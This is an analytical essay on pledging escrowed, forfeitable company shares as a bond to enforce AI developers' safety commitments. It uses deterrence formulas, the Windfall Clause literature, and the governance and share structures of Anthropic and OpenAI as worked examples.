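# Escrowed and forfeitable equity as a safety bond for AI developers

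## What it means to pledge shares on a safety promise

An equity bond is a pledge of company shares that the holder loses if the company breaks a stated promise. An AI developer's promise would concern safety, such as testing a model before releasing it or holding back training until certain protections are in place. The bond is meant to make breaking the promise expensive for the people who would decide to break it. It combines devices that banks, employers and courts already use.

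Suppose a founder owns 2% of an AI company worth $500 billion, a stake of $10 billion. The company has promised to run specified tests before it releases any new model, such as a test of whether the model helps people make biological weapons. The founder hands $1 billion of the shares to an independent escrow agent. If the company releases a model without running the tests, the agent gives the shares to a charity named in the contract. The founder gets them back after five years without a breach. No frontier AI developer is known to have done anything like this.

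A share is a unit of ownership, or equity, in a company. Its holder has a claim on whatever value remains after the company has paid its debts, and usually a vote. "Bond" has its older meaning here, something of value put up as security for a promise, as a defendant puts up bail. In escrow, an independent third party holds an asset and releases it only on agreed conditions. The founder in the example is the pledger, and the charity is the beneficiary. The untested release is the trigger, the event that causes the founder to lose the shares under the contract.

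Employees usually earn their shares over years of service, a process called vesting. Forfeiture is the loss of shares that are still unvested, in escrow or otherwise subject to a condition. Clawback is the recovery of shares or money that the holder already has. Forfeiture is easier to carry out because it only requires withholding the shares, while a clawback requires the holder to return something they may already have spent.

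### Promises without a penalty

Most safety commitments by AI developers are voluntary, and a company that breaks one usually faces no penalty beyond embarrassment. In 2023 the White House obtained eight such commitments from leading companies. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke them into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on what each had published by the end of 2024. The average was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On protecting model weights (the learned numbers a thief would need to run a model), the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A company that scored zero may still protect its weights, because the scorers counted only public evidence and the companies had mostly not promised to publish any. The same lack of public evidence would make the promises hard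 to enforce.

Companies have since written longer documents, usually called safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Most companies reserved phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for the steps that would hurt them, such as pausing development. A California law, SB 53, fines companies up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks, though Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as a violation. The founder in the example, with 2% of the company, would bear $20,000 of a $1 million fine.

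### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had the highest score of the twelve, at 34%. Its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, was first published in September 2023 and built from if-then commitments to put given safeguards in place if a model reached a given level of dangerous capability. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the first version as committing Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. The promise was still there in May 2025, when version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company to monitor each model during training. If the model matched or surpassed one that already required a stricter security standard, the company would stop training until it met that standard.

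The promise was always conditional. Anthropic reserved the right, in a footnote to the same version, to lower its safeguards if a rival passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. The board could also amend the whole policy.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, dated 24 February 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" about the recommendations. The new safety roadmap contains public goals that the company grades itself on but expressly does not treat as hard commitments. Anthropic keeps two promises to delay, both conditional on competitors. One applies if Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon. The other applies if every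 competitor at that level can make a strong case that its own risks are contained, in which case Anthropic will hold back until it matches them.

Anthropic (2026) gave its reasons in the announcement. The capability thresholds were much blurrier than expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low. But passing them did not establish that the risk was high, and longer laboratory studies finished only after stronger models had arrived. Governments had moved slowly. Some of the safeguards foreseen for later models were probably beyond any single company. The research organisation RAND had called security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". The broader argument was that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the least careful set the pace, and the world may end up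 less safe than if nobody had stopped.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, went further in a personal essay published the same day, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He argued that rigid commitments are hard to get right years in advance and can tie a company to measures that turn out to be bad for safety. He also described feeling enormous pressure to find that a model had not crossed one of the upper thresholds, because declaring that it had would have obliged Anthropic, under its own policy, to pause or slow down alone. He did not think the company had made unreasonable calls, but he wished the pressure were not there.

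That is also a good argument against equity bonds. If a founder stands to lose $1 billion when the company concludes that its model is dangerous, the pressure Karnofsky describes gets worse, and it falls on someone who can influence that conclusion. The argument is much weaker against a bond that is forfeited for a clear-cut act, such as releasing a model before publishing the test results, because nobody has to judge how dangerous the model is.

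A second difficulty is that a company can withdraw a promise without breaking it. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause in February 2026, following its own procedure, before the situation it feared had arisen. A bond that covered only breaches would have cost the pledgers nothing. To have any effect, the contract would have had to fix the wording of the promise on the day of the pledge and treat withdrawal as a trigger for forfeiture. But it would then also have penalized Anthropic's founders for a revision that, if the company's reasons are sound, improved its safety work. Letting an outside body approve amendments would partly solve this, though the bond's effectiveness would then depend on that body.

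A company can also be cautious without a bond. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company's newly listed shares opened about 7% higher. One morning's trading is weak evidence, especially after an announcement that covered so much else, but it counts against the assumption that caution always costs shareholders money. Outsiders could not have relied on the delay beforehand, however, because Anthropic was free to decide against it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called the company's recent measures voluntary first steps "which we hope to formalize over time", and a bond would be one way to do that.

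### Why shares

Part of the case for using equity comes from limited liability, the rule that a company's owners can, with rare exceptions, lose only what they have invested in it. If the company causes more damage than it can pay for, the victims receive no compensation for the rest.

Suppose that if the $500 billion company released a model untested, there would be a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster costing $2 trillion. Suppose also that the company has no debts or insurance and, generously, that it could raise its full market value to pay its victims. The expected damage is $2 billion, but the owners' expected loss is only $500 million, because they can't lose more than the company is worth. The remaining $1.5 billion falls on other people. The founder with 2% has an expected loss of $10 million on a $10 billion stake, and that figure would be the same if the disaster were ten times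 as large.

An equity bond leaves this cap in place, because the disaster would make the founder's shares worthless whether or not they were pledged. But it also makes the founder forfeit the pledged shares for breaching the promise, even if no harm follows. In the example, the founder is certain to lose $1 billion for the untested release if someone detects it and the contract holds. That is a hundred times the expected loss from the disaster, though it may or may not exceed what the founder gains from the release. For improbable but enormous dangers, the bond's main attraction is that the loss takes effect without anyone having to wait for the catastrophe or prove who caused it.

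The other reason is that shares are what these people have. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed in November 2026, the largest initial public offering on record, and describes Amodei as a billionaire. Founders and early employees of such companies probably hold much of their wealth in company stock, though a listed company has to disclose only the holdings of its directors, top officers and largest shareholders. A founder who could not find $1 billion in cash may be able to pledge that much in shares within a week. The drawback is that the value of the pledge rises and falls with the company's fortunes.

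### Four choices in the contract

Anyone drafting an equity bond has to settle whose shares are at stake, who holds them, what triggers the loss and who receives them.

The people best suited to pledge shares are those who can prevent a breach. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and how it affects development and release. Pledging their shares would give them a direct financial stake in that decision. An engineer who pledged shares on the same promise would be risking them on somebody else's conduct. Investors fall somewhere in between, since they have large holdings but their influence depends on their votes and board seats.

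The threat of forfeiture is credible only if the right party holds the shares. If the company holds them, its executives can quietly decide not to enforce the pledge, and they would be deciding about their own money. The company can also use its power to cancel shares for other purposes, as OpenAI did with exit agreements that put departing employees' equity at risk if they criticised the company. An escrow agent takes the shares out of the company's control but has no expertise in AI, so the contract needs someone else to judge whether a breach has occurred.

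Existing safety frameworks are too vague to trigger a forfeiture, because no one could establish that a company had broken a promise to consider pausing as appropriate. Wang and colleagues recommend that a commitment state its specific goal and the evidence that would show the company had met it, and a bond needs at least that much. A promise to publish the results of six specified tests before release would be clear enough, but a promise to keep catastrophic risk low would not, although it is closer to what everyone cares about. Making a promise narrow enough for an outsider to check is likely to leave out much of what made it valuable.

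The simplest arrangement is for the company to take back forfeited shares and cancel them, but it is also the weakest. Cancellation makes every remaining share worth slightly more, so colleagues and investors who may have wanted the breach gain from the pledger's loss. Giving the shares to a charity or a compensation fund avoids this. A safety organisation that stood to receive the shares would have a strong reason to look for breaches, but an equally strong reason to allege them whether or not they had occurred.

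### Proposals and practice

No frontier developer is publicly known to have adopted a share-backed safety bond. Proposals may exist in policy memos or forum posts under other names, such as performance bond or founder escrow. Without a known example, how a bond would work at an AI company must mostly be inferred from other fields.

Researchers have studied a related idea, the Windfall Clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020. Under it, AI companies commit in advance to donate a large part of any extremely large profits. Like an equity bond, it is a financial pledge the developer makes early, but success triggers it rather than a breach. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) used an existing model of a race between developers to examine whether the clause would still make companies more careful. Each developer chooses a safety level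 *s* between 0 and 1, which is also the chance of avoiding disaster if that developer wins. Choosing more safety slows the developer down. When the developers know each other's capabilities, the winner chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is the winner's lead over the runner-up and *e* measures how bad it is to see a rival win, on a scale where 1 is as bad as the disaster.

With a lead of 0.2 and *e* at 0.8, the winner's safety is 0.25. If every developer pledges half the prize to good causes, and regards such a donation as only 0.2 times as bad as disaster, losing the race becomes less bad for them. The effective value of *e* falls to about 0.44, and the winner's safety rises to 0.45. The Windfall Clause works by shrinking the prize for everyone in the race, whereas an equity bond puts a price on one particular act without changing the prize.

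The result assumes that the winner pays up. Bova and colleagues repeat a concern from O'Keefe's group that a company with such winnings might be able to disrupt legal proceedings and avoid paying. Shares in escrow are less exposed to this risk because the pledger hands them over before winning. Bova and colleagues also suggest that the clause should take effect only once every competitor has signed. An equity bond could copy that condition, so that each founder's pledge takes effect only once the rival founders have made theirs. This would partly answer Anthropic's objection to binding itself alone, but a single refusal would keep all the pledges inactive.

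## How the threat of losing shares changes the decision to break a promise

In the earlier example, a founder with $10 billion in shares could lose $1 billion of them if the company releases a model without the promised tests. Whether that threat prevents the release depends on how likely the forfeiture is and how much the founder would gain from the release. Economists analyzed the same trade-off for employees in the 1970s.

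In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and the Compensation of Enforcers*, Becker and Stigler (1974) asked how a government should pay officials who might take bribes. An official will stay honest if the job pays so well that the risk of losing it outweighs the bribe. Wages that high are expensive, but the government can recoup the cost by charging new officials an entrance fee. The fee is in effect a bond, which the official earns back by staying honest.

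In *Workers' Trust Funds and the Logic of Wage Profiles*, Akerlof and Katz (1989) show that if a worker gains *v* from shirking and the employer detects it with probability *p*, a bond of at least *v*/*p* removes the temptation. For a gain of $1,000 and a one-in-ten chance of detection, the bond has to be at least $10,000. They also show that a bond built up gradually from withheld wages is a poor substitute for one posted at the start, because a new worker has nothing to lose yet and will shirk until the fund is large enough. This is a reason to have founders pledge shares they already own.

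Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, applied similar reasoning to contracts between businesses, where one side often has to make an investment that is useless outside the relationship. For example, a supplier that builds a factory to serve a single customer then depends on that customer. The customer can reassure the supplier by handing over a "hostage", something it will lose if it behaves badly. The hostage doesn't have to be worth anything to the party it reassures. *Commitments by Hostage Posting* (Raub 2009), a survey of later research, gives the example of an employee who buys a house near a new job. The house is no use to the employer, but it makes leaving more expensive. A hostage deters if it is worth more to the person who posts it than they would gain by breaking trust. Forfeiting shares therefore deters just as well if the shares go to a charity.

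### How large the pledge has to be

Suppose the founder's shares are worth *W* if the company keeps its promise, and the founder has pledged a fraction *f* of them. Breaking the promise would raise the company's value by a proportion *g* (so *g* = 0.2 means a 20% rise) and would lead to forfeiture with probability *p*. Suppose also that the founder cares only about the average value of the shares they end up with, and ignore for now any fall in the share price when the forfeiture happens. There are three possible outcomes:

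- If the company keeps the promise, the founder has *W*.
- If it breaks the promise and the founder escapes forfeiture, the founder has *W*(1 + *g*).
- If it breaks the promise and the founder loses the pledge, the founder has *W*(1 + *g*)(1 − *f*).

Weighting the last two by their probabilities gives an average of *W*(1 + *g*)(1 − *pf*) after a breach. The pledge deters the founder if this is no more than *W*. Dividing both sides by *W* gives

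(1 + *g*)(1 − *pf*) ≤ 1, which is the same as *pf* ≥ *g*/(1 + *g*).

The fraction of shares a person must pledge does not depend on the size of their holding. A founder with $10 billion and an engineer with $1 million would have to pledge the same fraction, because a larger holding increases the gain and the loss from a breach in the same proportion.

If a breach would raise the company's value by 20% and has an even chance of leading to forfeiture, *g*/(1 + *g*) is one sixth, and the founder has to pledge a third of their shares to cancel the expected gain. For a founder with a $10 billion holding, the breach raises its value to $12 billion but brings a 50% chance of losing $4 billion, so the expected value is still $10 billion.

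If the chance of forfeiture is only 10%, the required fraction is 1.67, so no pledge is large enough. A founder who pledged every share would still have $10.8 billion on average after the breach.

To deter a breach that would make the company five times as valuable (*g* = 4), *pf* has to reach 0.8. The founder could pledge all their shares and face an 80% chance of forfeiture, or pledge 80% of them and face certain forfeiture.

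The $1 billion pledge in the original example is a tenth of the founder's holding. If forfeiture were certain, it would deter any breach that raised the company's value by less than about 11%, or $56 billion. If the chance of forfeiture, *p*, were 50%, the limit would drop to about 5%. Even 50% may be optimistic, because someone has to detect the breach, whoever judges it has to agree that it was one, and the forfeiture has to survive a legal challenge. If those steps have chances of 90%, 80% and 70%, *p* is about 50%.

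For some breaches, *g* may be zero or negative. Anthropic's shares rose the morning after it announced a delay in November 2026. A founder who expected investors to react badly to haste would not need a bond to keep the promise.

### Why a bigger pledge cannot always make up for weak detection

In the simplest theory of bonding, a large enough penalty makes up for a low chance of detection. *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* (Dickens, Katz and colleagues, 1989) shows that an employer who could demand bonds of any size would spend nothing on monitoring. But real employers monitor a great deal. Even on a narrow definition, about 7% of American private-sector workers outside farming were supervisors or inspectors in 1983. Dickens and colleagues conclude that something must limit the size of bonds, and that employers make up the difference with supervision and higher wages.

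A founder can't pledge more than all of their shares, and the pledged shares become more valuable if cutting corners succeeds. In the case with a 20% gain (*g*) and a 10% chance of forfeiture (*p*), $1 billion of pledged shares becomes $1.2 billion after the breach, and the founder keeps it nine times out of ten. The pledge is then worth $1.08 billion on average, more than if the company had kept its promise. Pledging more shares doesn't help, because each share is also worth more to the founder on average after a breach. This happens whenever *p* is below *g*/(1 + *g*), which is exactly when no pledge is large enough to deter a breach. A stake fixed in dollars would avoid this problem because its value would not rise with the share price.

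The same property is an advantage if the forfeiture does happen, because the founder then loses shares worth $1.2 billion, and the penalty has grown along with the prize. Shares are therefore good security only where detection is reliable. For a release that everyone can see, *p* might be high. For a promise about what the company does with a model internally, *p* could easily be too low for any pledge to work, and the remedy would be better inspection.

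The limit is less strict for a founder who dislikes risk. Suppose all of the founder's wealth is in the shares and each halving of it hurts equally, however rich they are (economists call this logarithmic utility). The fraction of shares they must pledge becomes 1 − (1 + *g*)^(−1/*p*). With a 20% gain and a 10% chance of forfeiture, pledging 84% of the shares would be enough, because a small risk of losing most of one's wealth outweighs a likely gain of 20%. That is still a very large pledge, and a founder with a few billion dollars in the bank would be much harder to deter.

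### Gains that are not in the share price

The analysis so far assumes that the founder cares only about money. People who run AI companies may also want to win the race, to be famous for it, or to control what the technology becomes. They may believe that the world would be worse off if a rival won. The value of their shares doesn't include these benefits, and a founder generally keeps the benefits after losing the pledged shares.

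Let *k* be what these benefits are worth to the founder, as a proportion of the holding. Adding *k* to the outcome of a breach changes the condition to

*pf* ≥ (*g* + *k*)/(1 + *g*).

With a 20% gain and even odds of forfeiture, the founder had to pledge a third of the holding. If being first is also worth $1 billion to a founder with a $10 billion holding, *k* is 0.1 and the required pledge rises to half. If being first is worth $4 billion, the founder has to pledge every share, and above that no pledge is enough at those odds. Even certain forfeiture of every share cannot deter a founder who would give up the whole holding to be first.

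The size of the holding now seems to matter again, since a benefit worth $1 billion is a tenth of a $10 billion holding but only a hundredth of a $100 billion one. This probably helps less than it appears to, because what people will pay for something they care about tends to rise with their wealth. A founder who would have given up $10 million to be first when they had $100 million might give up $1 billion now that they have $10 billion, in which case *k* hasn't changed.

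Great wealth weakens both the financial penalty for breaking a promise and the financial temptation to break it. A founder who goes from $10 billion to $9 billion can still buy almost anything they could before, and going from $10 billion to $12 billion makes just as little difference to their life. The private benefit of breaking the promise remains, and a bond is a weak instrument against that.

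Founders who break a promise out of conviction are harder to deter than those who do so out of vanity. In the Windfall Clause model described earlier, developers took more risks the worse they thought it would be for a rival to win. A founder who believes that a rival's victory would raise the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point may think preventing it is well worth losing $1 billion. Anthropic made this type of argument when it gave up its unilateral promise to pause, saying that if it paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace. So an equity bond is likely to work better on founders who are motivated by money than on those who think they are saving the world, and it can't be used to tell which of the latter are right.

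A founder may also have private motives for keeping the promise, such as conscience or a fear that the best researchers will leave after a breach. These make *k* smaller, or even negative, so a modest pledge may be enough. But the bond itself may weaken these motives. Dickens and colleagues suspect that employers avoid bonds mainly because workers see them as unfair or as a sign of distrust, and respond by doing less than they would have done if simply asked. That reaction seems less likely when founders volunteer the pledge, but it may be a problem if a company imposes one on its staff.

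A penalty that made winning less likely would reduce the expected benefit of winning. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race with such a penalty. Taking precautions costs money and slows a developer down, while skipping them raises its risk of a disaster. Two developers can agree to take precautions, and one that agrees and then skips them loses speed for the rest of the race. Developers that never agreed face no penalty. Han and colleagues found that these commitments led to good outcomes for the group in every short race they considered, whereas penalising all risk-taking could also discourage risks worth taking. Their model leaves out harm to bystanders, since a disaster destroys only the careless developer's own winnings. An equity bond would not reproduce the penalty, because a company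 can keep training models as fast as before after its founder loses $1 billion of shares.

### When the prize outgrows the stake

Some people expect advanced AI to produce far larger gains than in the case where breaking the promise makes the company five times as valuable. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how such gains affect promises between states, and how the United States could reassure its rivals that it would not use a decisive lead in AI to threaten their survival. One option is for the United States to place money, other assets or computing power with a third party, which would return them only if the United States kept its word. Patell and Guest consider this more promising than relying on reputation, because a country with overwhelming power may no longer care what others think of it.

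A stake deters a broken promise only if it looks large to whoever holds power when the time comes to break it. The power-shift problem is that a sum that is painful today may be trivial to a country that powerful AI has made immensely rich. In one model of this problem, a state that wants to exploit its lead holds back only if the stake is at least as large as what it would gain by breaking the promise.

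Using shares as the stake solves some of this problem. Patell and Guest suggest that a stake could grow with the economy, or consist of things that AI won't make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts. Shares in the company that wins the race gain value without any adjustment. However large *g* becomes, *g*/(1 + *g*) stays below 1, so in principle a founder who cares only about money and is certain to lose every share will always keep the promise.

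Pledging a tenth of the shares would do little to deter a breach that made the company far more valuable. If a founder's stake is worth $10 billion and a breach would make the company a hundred times as valuable, the stake would grow to $1 trillion, and forfeiting a tenth of it would still leave $900 billion. To deter that breach, the founder would have to pledge 99% of the shares and be certain to lose them. Even that would work only if winning had no attraction beyond the money.

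The chance of forfeiture may also fall as the prize grows. Patell and Guest worry that an aggressive state could take its stake back by force. A company can't do that while courts and police still have power over it, but it could outspend any charity on lawyers, and a government that depended on its models might be reluctant to see its leaders punished. With *g* rising and *p* falling, the condition would then fail.

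The founder in the example could also wait until year six to release the untested model, because the shares are returned after five years without a breach. Patell and Guest raise the same objection to returning a state's assets on a fixed date. They propose either returning the stake a set time after AI reaches some named level, or leaving it in escrow indefinitely in a form the owner can still use, such as AI chips housed in a foreign country and operated remotely. Shares could work in a similar way if the contract let the founder keep voting them. But if the founder never expects to get the shares back, they have already lost much of their value to the founder, and the threat of forfeiting them is weaker.

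Another problem is that intentions change, perhaps especially as power comes within reach. Patell and Guest call this the type-shift problem, and it seems to apply to founders almost unchanged. Someone who sincerely makes a safety promise in 2026 may feel differently two years later with a rival a month behind, so the size of the pledge has to reflect the later temptation.

### Ordinary breaches and insincere promises

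Most safety promises involve much lower stakes than world-changing power. If skipping a set of tests would bring a release forward by two weeks and add 2% to the company's value, a founder facing even odds of forfeiture would need to pledge only about 4% of their shares to offset the gain. The $1 billion pledge is more than twice that. Such breaches are probably much more common than a grab for decisive advantage, and a bond that deterred them would be useful even if it failed in the extreme case.

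A bond might also show who is unreliable before anyone is tempted to break a promise. Raub credits Williamson with separating two effects of a hostage. It binds the person who posts it, and it screens out people who were never going to keep their word, because they won't post one. Raub's own model shows that screening works only if posting the hostage is a greater burden for unreliable people than for reliable ones. Patell and Guest doubt that screening works among states, because an aggressive state usually has more to gain from being believed than a restrained one, so it will copy whatever signal the restrained one sends.

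Whether a dishonest founder would pledge shares to look honest depends mostly on the chance of forfeiture. Suppose the founder plans a breach that will raise the company's value by 20%. With a 10% chance of forfeiture, pledging $1 billion of shares costs this founder $120 million on average, which may be a cheap way to win over customers and regulators. An honest founder could also lose the shares if an arbiter wrongly found a breach. Raub notes that people will refuse to post a very valuable hostage if they might lose it through no fault of their own. A 5% chance of a wrongful finding would cost the honest founder $50 million on average. That is close enough to the dishonest founder's cost that a refusal to pledge is weak evidence of dishonesty. If the chance of forfeiture after a real breach were 90%, the dishonest founder's expected cost would be $1.08 billion, and few people would pay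 that just to look trustworthy.

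## Founders, employees and investors as pledgers

The calculations so far assume that whoever stands to lose the shares also decides whether the company keeps its promise. In a real company, many people with large stakes have little influence over safety, and some of those who do have influence own no shares. A good pledger has influence over the decision, a stake large enough to matter and the means to survive losing it. The pledge also shouldn't create new problems, such as a reason to cover up a breach. Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company publishes before it lists its shares, provides enough information to apply these tests to one frontier developer in some detail.

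### Founders can lose their wealth and keep control

Anthropic's seven co-founders own nearly equal stakes. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, estimated from the prospectus that each has about 240 million shares, or 1.4% of the company, and together they have roughly 10%. At the listing price of $83 a share, each stake was worth about $20 billion, twice the holding of the founder in the earlier example.

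Their control of the company hardly depends on those shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters but has no economic rights. It belongs to the Founder LLC, whose only members are the seven founders. The public buys Class A shares, which have one vote each but together can never carry more than 49.9% of the votes. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that new stock can't dilute the Class F share. The share lapses only if the Founder LLC has fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days.

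A founder stays in the Founder LLC by keeping at least 2% of the Class A shares they held at the listing (Sataua 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). At the listing price, 2% is about $400 million. A founder could therefore pledge the other $19.6 billion, lose all of it for breaking a safety commitment, and still help decide how the controlling share votes. This makes a bond easier to agree to, since founders don't have to risk their control. It also makes the bond weaker, because keeping control, one of the private benefits (*k* in the earlier formula), may be a founder's reason for breaking the commitment.

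A contract could also put control at stake. If the founders pledged more than 98% of their shares, any founder who forfeited them would drop out of the Founder LLC, and the Class F share would lapse if five of the seven dropped out. A simpler contract would make membership itself forfeitable, so that a founder lost their say along with $1 billion of shares. A founder who cared little about losing the money might care much more about losing their say. But founders would be much less willing to sign, and if only one of them lost their membership, the other six would still control the share.

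Dario Amodei, as chief executive, and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to release a model. The Class F share doesn't confer that power. The founders use their votes to choose three of the seven directors, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, chooses the other four. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the legal scholar Kevin Frazier had seen nothing in the prospectus that explicitly requires the company to defer to the board on questions like a risky release. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from a close reading that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

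The founders as a group are therefore hard to remove, but they don't have equal influence over a release. Chris Olah leads research on how models work internally, and Jack Clark heads the Anthropic Institute. If either pledged shares, he would be risking them on a decision that is mainly Amodei's. But the seven founders have to agree on how to vote a controlling share, so they can put real pressure on one another, and a joint pledge by all of them therefore seems reasonable.

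### How a promise to give shares away weakens a bond

The founders have also promised to give 80% of their equity to philanthropy, which came to $112 billion at the listing price. The prospectus describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent that are not legally binding (quoted in Canelakes 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). The founders haven't settled the timing, amounts or recipients.

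The promise Anthropic's founders made to charity would move their shares to other people, as an equity bond would. But a bond is binding, and the founder loses the shares only after a breach. Anthropic's founders could withdraw their promise, and it doesn't depend on whether they keep their safety commitments.

A founder's promise to give away wealth could make forfeiting a bond much less painful for them. Take a founder with $20 billion who plans to give away $16 billion and keep $4 billion. If the founder pledges $2 billion of shares and forfeits them, they can count the loss towards the $16 billion, give away the other $14 billion and still keep $4 billion. The loss then falls on the charities that would have received the $2 billion.

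The founder may care about those charities, in which case the loss still hurts. But it hurts less if the forfeited shares also go to a good cause. Suppose the founder values a dollar in the hands of the beneficiary at a fraction *v* of a dollar under their own control. Each dollar forfeited then costs them only 1 − *v*, and the condition for deterrence becomes

*pf*(1 − *v*) ≥ *g*/(1 + *g*),

where *p*, *f* and *g* are the same as before. With a 20% gain and even odds of forfeiture, the required pledge rises from a third of the founder's shares to two thirds if *v* is one half, and if *v* is above two thirds, pledging everything is not enough. A beneficiary that the founder has no wish to support, such as the national treasury, would keep *v* low.

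Giving shares away also leaves the founder with fewer to pledge. According to Lichtenberg, Amodei has already moved 4.6 million shares into donor-advised funds, accounts that hold gifts until the donor recommends a charity. Amodei no longer owns these shares but still votes them. If a founder with $20 billion gives away 80%, a private benefit worth $1 billion rises from 5% of the founder's holding to 25%. With the same gain and odds, and a beneficiary the founder doesn't value, the fraction the founder must pledge rises from 42% to 75%. A bond would therefore work better if founders posted it before giving most of their shares away.

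### A chief executive with no shares to pledge

At OpenAI, the person with the most control over releases may have no equity to put in escrow. *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026) reported in February 2026 that chief executive Sam Altman owned no equity in the company. Under OpenAI's safety framework, as Stokel-Walker describes it, Altman or someone he designates makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release. A safety committee within the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, can halt a release.

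Altman could pledge other assets. Fore cites a Forbes estimate that he was worth $3.1 billion, partly from investments in companies such as Reddit and the fusion developer Helion. Those stakes would have one advantage over OpenAI shares, because their price probably wouldn't rise much if OpenAI cut corners.

OpenAI could also grant Altman shares and place all of them in escrow. That would give him a new financial interest in the company's growth, so whether the escrow deterred a breach would depend heavily on the odds of forfeiture. Suppose the grant is worth $10 billion and a breach would raise the company's value by 20%. If the chance of forfeiture were 50%, the breach would cost him $4 billion on average. If it were 10%, he would gain $800 million on average, and the grant would have made him a less safe decision-maker than if he held no shares.

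The OpenAI Foundation holds 26% of the company and can appoint and remove every company director, which are reasons to prefer it as a pledger, but its shares are already meant for charitable purposes. If it forfeited some of them, the Foundation's own directors would lose no money, and the loss would fall on the people its grants would have helped.

### Employees and decisions they did not make

OpenAI's stock pay averaged $1.5 million across about 4,000 employees in 2025, according to Fore, who cites the *Wall Street Journal*. That totals about $6 billion. The shares are probably most of what many of these employees own, so forfeiting them would hurt far more than losing $1 billion would hurt a founder. But very few of these employees decide when to release a model.

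Supporters of collective liability would answer that staff can still influence the decision, since engineers can object, refuse to do the work or warn the board. But each engineer has little reason to do so alone. Suppose all 4,000 employees pledge $150,000 each, a tenth of a year's stock pay, for a total of $600 million. If one engineer's objection lowers the chance of forfeiture by one percentage point, it saves the workforce $6 million on average, but only $1,500 of that belongs to the engineer, who might lose their job for objecting.

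Employees are much more powerful when they act together. OpenAI's board fired Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four days later, after what Stokel-Walker calls an unprecedented employee revolt and huge pressure from investors, Altman was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. The crisis also cast doubt on a pending tender offer, an organised sale in which staff could sell some of their shares.

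The revolt shows that staff can reverse a board's decision within days. The employees' motives are less clear. They had money at stake, but they may also have been loyal to Altman or afraid that the company would collapse. They also weren't knowingly overruling a safety decision, since an independent review later found that the firing came from a breakdown in trust. Even so, their shares gave them a reason to side with whoever seemed most likely to protect the company's value. In a dispute over delaying a profitable model, that could easily be the person who wanted to release it.

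A small pledge wouldn't change which side employees were on, because the 11% limit for a founder who pledges a tenth of their shares also applies to employees.

Pledging shares gives everyone who does it some reason to prevent a breach, but the worst side effect is that they also have a reason to keep quiet once one has happened. An engineer who reported a breach would cost 3,999 colleagues $150,000 each. Insiders are often the only people who know about a breach, so a bond covering the whole staff could make forfeiture less likely and weaken the founders' bond as well. The contract could let anyone who reports a breach keep their own shares, but they would still have to face colleagues who had lost theirs.

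Tying each employee's loss to their own conduct would be fairer and probably more effective. Anthropic already does this for a different purpose. Its non-founder employees receive Class E stock, which carries votes on a few matters and no economic rights. They lose this stock if they go to work for a rival, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). A safety version could cover only the few people who run the required tests or certify the results, and take their shares if they falsified the results.

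Some staff might volunteer to put up shares as a bond if the company rewarded them for it. About half of Anthropic's employees take part in an equity donation programme, in which the company adds up to three shares for every one they pledge to charity. Canelakes cites an estimate that they have pledged about $23 billion of stock. These employees chose to give shares to causes they presumably like, so the programme is weak evidence of how many would risk losing shares as a punishment.

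### Investors have the largest stakes and few votes

Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic by June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). CFi.CN's *Anthropic 1210亿云承诺 谷歌真实获利远超持股* (2026) valued the Anthropic stake of Google's parent, Alphabet, at about $189 billion in early December. Either company could lose billions of dollars without being in financial danger.

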